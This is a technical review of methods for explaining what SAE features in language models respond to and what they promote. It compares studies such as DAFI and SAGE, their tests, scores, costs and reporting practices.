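They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write explanations from three kinds of evidence. For activating examples, they mostly reused published explanations. For vocabulary projection, GPT-4o mini received the 50 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most and the 50 that it suppresses most. The third kind, token change, uses steering. They ran the model being studied on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, ran it again with the feature clamped to a high value, and averaged the change in each token's logit over all positions and prompts. They then gave GPT-4o mini the 20 tokens whose logits increased most and the 20 whose logits decreased most. Unlike vocabulary projection, token change includes how later layers process the feature.

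Each explanation then went through an input test and an output test. For the input test, another language model read the explanation and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The explanation passed if the feature's average peak activation was higher on the first five. This test is lenient because an explanation that is far too broad can pass if a few of its sentences happen to contain an activating word.

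For the output test, the researchers steered the model under study with the feature while it generated 12 short texts, and did the same with each of two random features. GPT-4o mini received the explanation and all three sets of texts, and had to pick the set that came from the explained feature. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The table gives pass rates in percent for three groups of SAE features. Margins of error are mostly between 2 and 3 points. "Together" means the explainer saw all the raw evidence at once, and "joined" means the researchers put the three finished explanations one after another.

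| Evidence | Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward: input / output | GPT-2 small, residual stream: input / output | GPT-2 small, feed-forward: input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| Token change | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| All three, together | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |
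| All three, joined | 39.1 / 55.5 | 42.4 / 46.9 | 24.4 / 37.2 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that each kind of evidence does best on its own side, input or output, and that combinations do best overall. This is clearly right on the input side, but on the output side the advantage is smaller and less consistent. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, explanations from activating examples passed 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the projection and 54.9% for token change. But in two of the three columns above, the projection did no better than activating examples. If the judge picks the right set whenever the explanation identifies it and guesses otherwise, a pass rate of 56.5% means that only about 35% of the explanations identified their feature's texts, and 49.2% means about 24%.

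Adding evidence about outputs improves the *input* score a lot, which seems odd. On GPT-2's residual-stream features, descriptions based on activating examples alone passed the input test 44.4% of the time, while those based on all three kinds of evidence passed 60.4%, even though the projection alone produced descriptions that passed only 23.7%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer, more informative description gives the sentence writer more chances to include an activating word. If so, part of the gain comes from length, which the lenient test doesn't penalise.

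Three graduate students also did the output test on 100 features, and a statistical comparison supported using the judge model in their place. Six graduate students rated explanations for 100 features on both the input and output sides. Their ratings followed the same overall pattern as the automated results, though the projection did slightly worse on outputs than in the automated test.

Both output methods produce lists of tokens, so they work poorly for features that are hard to express in words, such as one that tracks position in the text.

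### Bringing "dead" features back

Output evidence can also help find inputs that activate a feature. In some SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, up to 29% of the features are "dead", meaning they were never active on the corpus used to describe them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and used the token lists from the projection and token change to guess what might activate them. For each feature, they tried 150 sentences that a language model wrote from the explanations and 1,450 random combinations of up to 32 tokens from the two lists.

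For 62% of the residual-stream features, at least one attempt activated the feature. For features from feed-forward layers, the figure was only 9.1%. In 73% of the successes, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. One revived feature had a projection full of words about games and players. It became active on a line about "player agency" and branching narratives, and steering with it made the model write about game tutorials and game balance.

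Any activation in about 1,600 attempts counted as a success, which is a lenient criterion. Giving random tokens the same number of attempts would show how much the output evidence contributed. A single token is also unlike ordinary text, so reviving a feature this way shows that it can activate, but not what usually activates it.

### Agents that test and revise

All of these explanations came from a single pass over the evidence. An agent can instead test and revise its explanation. *SAGE* does this on the input side. GPT-5 proposes several explanations from a feature's top ten examples and writes test sentences for each. After measuring the activations, it accepts, rejects or refines each explanation, or keeps it and tries a different sentence.

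The paper compares the results with Neuronpedia-style explanations for 120 features in three models. On average, the share of newly written sentences that reached at least half of the feature's top activation rose from 0.30 with the Neuronpedia-style explanations to 0.59. The correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out text rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71. The paper treats the sentence test as a test of "causal validity", but the test only measures what activates the feature, because it doesn't involve intervening on the feature.

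In a typical correction, *SAGE* found that a feature Neuronpedia described as detecting English contractions with "n't" was active on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". A narrower explanation makes it easier to write sentences that activate the feature, which may be why the sentence test improved so much more than the correlation.

Liu and colleagues built an agent that covers both ends, DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation). It writes three explanations for each feature: one for what activates it, one for what it promotes, and a functional explanation that connects them. In their illustration, a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", so the functional explanation is that text about cats makes affectionate words more likely. Each part has its own test:

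| Explanation | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Share of matching sentences that activate the feature (Act), and share of closely related sentences outside the explanation that don't (Bnd) | Both at least 0.8 |
| Output | Share of the logit increase that the explanation covers, minus a penalty | 0.5 |
| Functional | A judge model rates the link between the two ends from 1 to 5 | 4 |

For the output test, DAFI steers at the token where the feature is most active, in text that activates it, and keeps the 30 tokens whose logits rise most ($T^+$) and the 30 whose logits fall most ($T^-$). A judge model decides whether each token fits the explanation ($a_v = 1$) or not ($a_v = 0$). If $\Delta(v)$ is the change in the logit of token $v$, the score is

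$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v\in T^+} a_v\,\Delta(v) \;-\; \sum_{v\in T^-} a_v\,|\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{v\in T^+}\Delta(v)}.$$

The penalty discourages vague explanations. Suppose steering raises "added" by 3, "append" by 2 and "extra" by 1, and lowers "supplementary" by 1.5. The explanation "words for adding" covers 5 of the 6 units of increase and scores 0.83. "Words for adding or for extra things" covers all 6 but scores 0.75 because it also covers "supplementary".

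This test measures changes in token probabilities rather than the text the model writes. A rare word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million counts for more than a common word whose probability doubles, although only the common word is likely to appear. An explanation can therefore pass without describing anything a reader would notice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test avoids this problem because it uses generated text.

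### How good DAFI's results are

On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's average input score (the harmonic mean of Act and Bnd) was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for *SAGE*. Its average output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for explanations from token change.

DAFI differed from *SAGE* mostly in Bnd, where it scored 91.2% against *SAGE*'s 72.8%. *SAGE*'s explanations were therefore often too narrow, which is consistent with how it gained on its own sentence test. DAFI also started ahead, with an input score of 82.1% before any revision.

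The comparison with token change is less fair. DAFI sees its output score and may revise its explanation up to ten times to raise it, whereas the token-change explanation gets one attempt and no feedback. On a larger set of 250 features, which includes these 100, DAFI's average output score before revision was 32.5%, not far above token change. Most of the 39-point gap therefore probably comes from revising against the score. The table shows the change for the larger set, with 50 features per layer:

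| Layer | Output score, before → after | Functional score, before → after | Passed all three tests, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 → 0.68 | 2.9 → 3.9 | 10% → 84% |
| 6 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 2.7 → 3.9 | 6% → 74% |
| 12 | 0.28 → 0.66 | 2.9 → 3.9 | 6% → 74% |
| 18 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 2.6 → 3.9 | 4% → 78% |
| 24 | 0.47 → 0.70 | 3.7 → 4.3 | 14% → 90% |

The share that passed everything rose from 8% to 80%. The 80% figure depends a lot on the pass marks, because the agent stops revising once it passes. Raising the output mark from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the share to 62.8%, and requiring a functional score of 5 lowers it to 16.4%.

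Small tests make the problem worse. The published averages are consistent with a design that uses five sentences for Act and five for Bnd. An explanation whose true Act is 0.7 would score at least 0.8 on five sentences 53% of the time. If the agent could draw new sentences up to two more times after failing, the explanation would pass about 90% of the time. A final test on fresh sentences that the agent never sees would remove the advantage of retrying.

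A smaller worry is that DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the explanations and judged them. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged the same evidence again, it agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions for outputs and 80.4% for functional explanations. Two of the researchers also rated 40 functional explanations without seeing the scores, and their pass decisions matched the judge's on 95% and 92.5% of them. These checks show that another reader would usually reach the same verdict on the same evidence, but they don't test whether the explanations hold on new prompts.

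### How often the two ends have different meanings

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the explanations from activating examples and from vocabulary projection by hand for 100 Gemma features, using only explanations that had passed both tests. They sorted the pairs into four groups:

- In 41% of cases the two were similar.
- In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together. One feature was active on political events and milestones, and its projection was about days, weeks and months.
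- In another 23% the projection gave a broader version of the concept in the activating examples.
- In 13% there was no clear relation.

Liu and colleagues sorted their 215 features with reliable explanations of both ends into three classes. In the 29.3% they called "Equivalent", both ends express the same concept, as when a feature is active on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". In the 63.7% they called "Shift", the two concepts differ but the evidence supports a link, as when a feature is active on currencies and promotes "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican". The remaining 7.0%, called "Break", have no established link, like the "progress" feature that promotes British usage.

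It is tempting to set the 70.7% that were not Equivalent beside the 59% that were not similar and say that the newer study confirms the older one, or that the problem is worse than people thought. But the two studies measured different things:

| | Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 100, half from feed-forward layers | 215, all from the residual stream |
| Evidence about the output | Vocabulary projection | Token changes under steering, in text that activates the feature |
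| Explanations | Written in one pass | Revised for up to ten rounds |
| Classified by | The researchers | A language model, with the researchers' review |
| A broader version of the same concept | "Abstraction", so not "similar" | No class of its own |

The last row matters most, because counting an abstraction as the same concept lowers the older share of differing pairs from 59% to 36%. The kind of output evidence probably also matters. Liu and colleagues note that in early layers, the projection often repeats the tokens that activate the feature, which would make the feature's input and output look more alike than they are. Their agent also revises its explanations to be more precise, so two descriptions that once matched loosely may no longer match.

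The class boundaries are also uncertain. When the two researchers labelled 40 features independently, they agreed on only 70% of them. There were 15 Break features, the same number as passed on input and output but failed the functional test. The classifier had access to the functional score, so Break may mean little more than that the agent found no convincing link. Both studies do support the conclusion that even a correct explanation of a feature's input is an unreliable guide to its output, and vice versa.

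### One feature, step by step

Feature 6750 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B shows how to combine both kinds of evidence. It failed all three of DAFI's tests at first and passed them all after five rounds. Liu and colleagues report the first and final results, so the steps between them in the order of work below are based on their method, with some additions.

The work begins with the evidence that is easy to collect: activating examples from the whole range of activations, and the vocabulary projection. If the corpus has few examples, one can try every token in a short template. Finding nothing at this stage may only mean that the feature needs context. Another feature in layer 18 was inactive on all 255,994 tokens when each was tested on its own, but when the agent put "Despite" before each token, 39 of them activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless".

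The next step is to explain the inputs and test the explanation with close negatives. DAFI's original explanation of feature 6750 mixed words for "added" with looser words about supplements. Testing sentences with "append" and sentences with "extra" would separate the two ideas. The explanation should include "extra" if the feature is active on it and exclude it otherwise. DAFI's repair guide gets this partly backwards, since it takes a low Bnd to mean that the explanation is too broad and recommends adding exclusions. Unless the test sentences were badly chosen, the explanation should be wider when Bnd is low.

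DAFI's final description covers words in several languages for adding something, including "added", "addition", "append" and "bolt on", and excludes "extra" and "supplementary". Its input score was 1.000, so the results matched the prediction for every test sentence, though there were probably only ten.

The interpreter then steers the feature in text where it is already active, preferably at a strength it reaches naturally. They write an explanation of the outputs without looking at the explanation of the inputs. For feature 6750, the output score was 0.934, so words for adding made up at least 93% of the logit increase among the promoted tokens. The interpreter should also run Gur-Arieh and colleagues' three-way test at this step, because DAFI never checks whether the written text changes. A judge should be able to tell the texts steered with feature 6750 from those steered with two other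 features.

Only then should the interpreter connect the text that activates the feature to the words it promotes. Here the link is simple because both concern adding. The functional explanation would be that in text about adding something, the feature makes further words for adding more likely. DAFI's judge gave this link 5 out of 5. Ablation can test the explanation directly: removing the feature should make such words less likely in ordinary sentences about adding.

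The last step is to repeat all the tests once, with new sentences and prompts, and to report those scores even if they are worse.

### When the two readings conflict

If the input and output explanations of a feature conflict, one of them may be wrong, so each should pass its own test before anyone tries to reconcile them. Researchers can test the input explanation on close negatives, and the output explanation by comparing the feature's effects with those of unrelated features at the same norm.

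If both hold up, the next step is to check whether the feature was steered in text that activates it, since an effect that looks unrelated on neutral prompts may make sense there.

A remaining difference may be a real mapping, like the one from currencies to countries, but a language model can connect almost any two things. DAFI found a layer-0 feature that is active on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". The feature's functional explanation is that isolation evokes strongly negative feelings. That may be right, but one could tell a similar story about many pairs of lists. A useful control is to pair each feature's input explanation with another feature's output explanation and have the judge rate these false pairs too. If many of them score 4 or more, a passing score is weak evidence of a real mapping.

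A functional explanation should also predict something new. If currency words lead the model towards countries, ablating the feature after "peso" should make "Mexican" less likely, and ablating it after "dinar" should do the same for "Iraqi". If no such prediction succeeds, the writer should give two separate explanations and say that nobody has found a link between them.

Sometimes one kind of evidence supports two different explanations. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found a feature for which "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" scored almost equally well on their tests. In such cases, their agent reports both and flags the feature as having several meanings, which is better than giving one vague description that covers both.

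### When to stop

In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's experiments, improvements tended to appear in the first one or two rounds. DAFI took 2.9 rounds on average. Of the 250 features, 145 needed at most two rounds and 8 reached the limit of ten. Long runs can also do harm, as Parkhamchuk and Payne saw when their agent reached a correct explanation and then refined it into a worse one.

A sensible rule is to stop when every part passes or when two rounds in a row bring no improvement, and to keep the best version instead of the latest. DAFI keeps the three explanations from a single round together, because a functional explanation only makes sense with the other two it was written for. A feature that still fails after about five rounds should be recorded as unexplained. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object to the assumption that every SAE feature has a meaning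 to find, and point out that some features may have computational roles that come from how the SAE was trained.

### What it costs for one feature and for a million

The table counts the tokens that language models process to write and test the explanations, but not the computation in the model under study. Claude Code is a general-purpose coding agent. Liu and colleagues gave it DAFI's steps and pass marks and set no limit on its budget.

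| Method | Tokens per feature | Tokens for a million features |
|---|---|---|
| Token change, one pass | 4,840 | 4.8 billion |
| DAFI | 758,000 | 758 billion |
| *SAGE* | 796,000 | 796 billion |
| Claude Code, no limit | 13.3 million | 13.3 trillion |

Claude Code passed all three tests on 19 of 25 features, a rate similar to DAFI's, but used about 17 times as many tokens. When Liu and colleagues based its token budget on DAFI's usage, it passed all three on 2 of the 25. Parkhamchuk and Payne's cheaper agent ran on a small model and used 60,000 to 350,000 tokens per feature, which cost $0.39 to $1.70.

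For one feature, these demands hardly matter, and it is worth doing every step in order. For a few dozen features, it helps to keep notes on which repairs worked. DAFI stores such notes. After working through 120 features, its pass rate on 50 others had risen from 58% to 92%, and the average number of rounds had fallen from 4.0 to 2.4. Most of the rise in the pass rate came from the first 20 features.

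The compute needed to collect evidence from the model under study scales differently. One pass over the corpus collects evidence for every feature at once, while short templates need extra scans for some features. Based on DAFI's figures, templates need less compute for up to about 50 features, and the corpus needs less beyond that.

Token change scales worse than it appears to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that for all the feed-forward neurons in Gemma 2 2B, it takes about 400 times less computation than activating examples. By their own figure for computation per token, however, that is enough to process only about 8,000 tokens. Each feature needs its own steered run on 1,024 tokens, so the estimate covers about eight features. Token change takes less computation than their corpus pass of 3.2 million tokens only up to about 3,100 features. A million features would need about a billion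 tokens, which is feasible on a small model but computationally demanding on a large one. Vocabulary projection needs only a matrix multiplication, so it takes little computation at any scale.

With a million features, the practical plan is to run one corpus pass and one projection for all of them, then have a language model use that evidence to write an input explanation and a provisional output explanation for each. This part is affordable. In 2024, EleutherAI put the cost of explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features from activating examples at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

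Researchers should then run the full procedure on every feature that someone intends to rely on. They should also run it on a random sample of features, because otherwise the error rate of a million explanations would be unknown. At DAFI's rate, a sample of 400 would take about 300 million tokens, and researchers could use it to estimate, to within about 5 percentage points, what share of the low-compute explanations are right.

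### What a report must state

The input and output explanations should stay in separate fields, even when they agree, because a reader who wants to build a detector needs different information from one who wants to steer the model. The entry should also name the model, layer, SAE and feature, the corpus, and the models that wrote and judged the explanations.

For the input side, the description should give Act and Bnd separately, the number of test sentences, and the range of activations that the explanation covers. For the output side, it should give the intervention and its strength, the tokens and prompts, how much the effect varied between prompts, and whether the test used token changes or written text. It should give separate evidence for the link between the two sides, or state that there is none. It should also state how many rounds of revision there were and whether the scores come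 from fresh tests.

For feature 6750, the entry might read: "This feature comes from a residual-stream SAE with about 16,000 features, at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. It is active on words for adding something, in several languages, but not on 'extra' or 'supplementary' (Act 1.0, Bnd 1.0). Steering it where it is active promotes words for adding (output score 0.93). This score is based on token changes, and the effect on written text was not tested. The model that wrote the explanation rated the link between the feature's activation and its output 5 out of 5, but the link was not tested by ablation. The explanation went through five rounds of revision and had no fresh final test."
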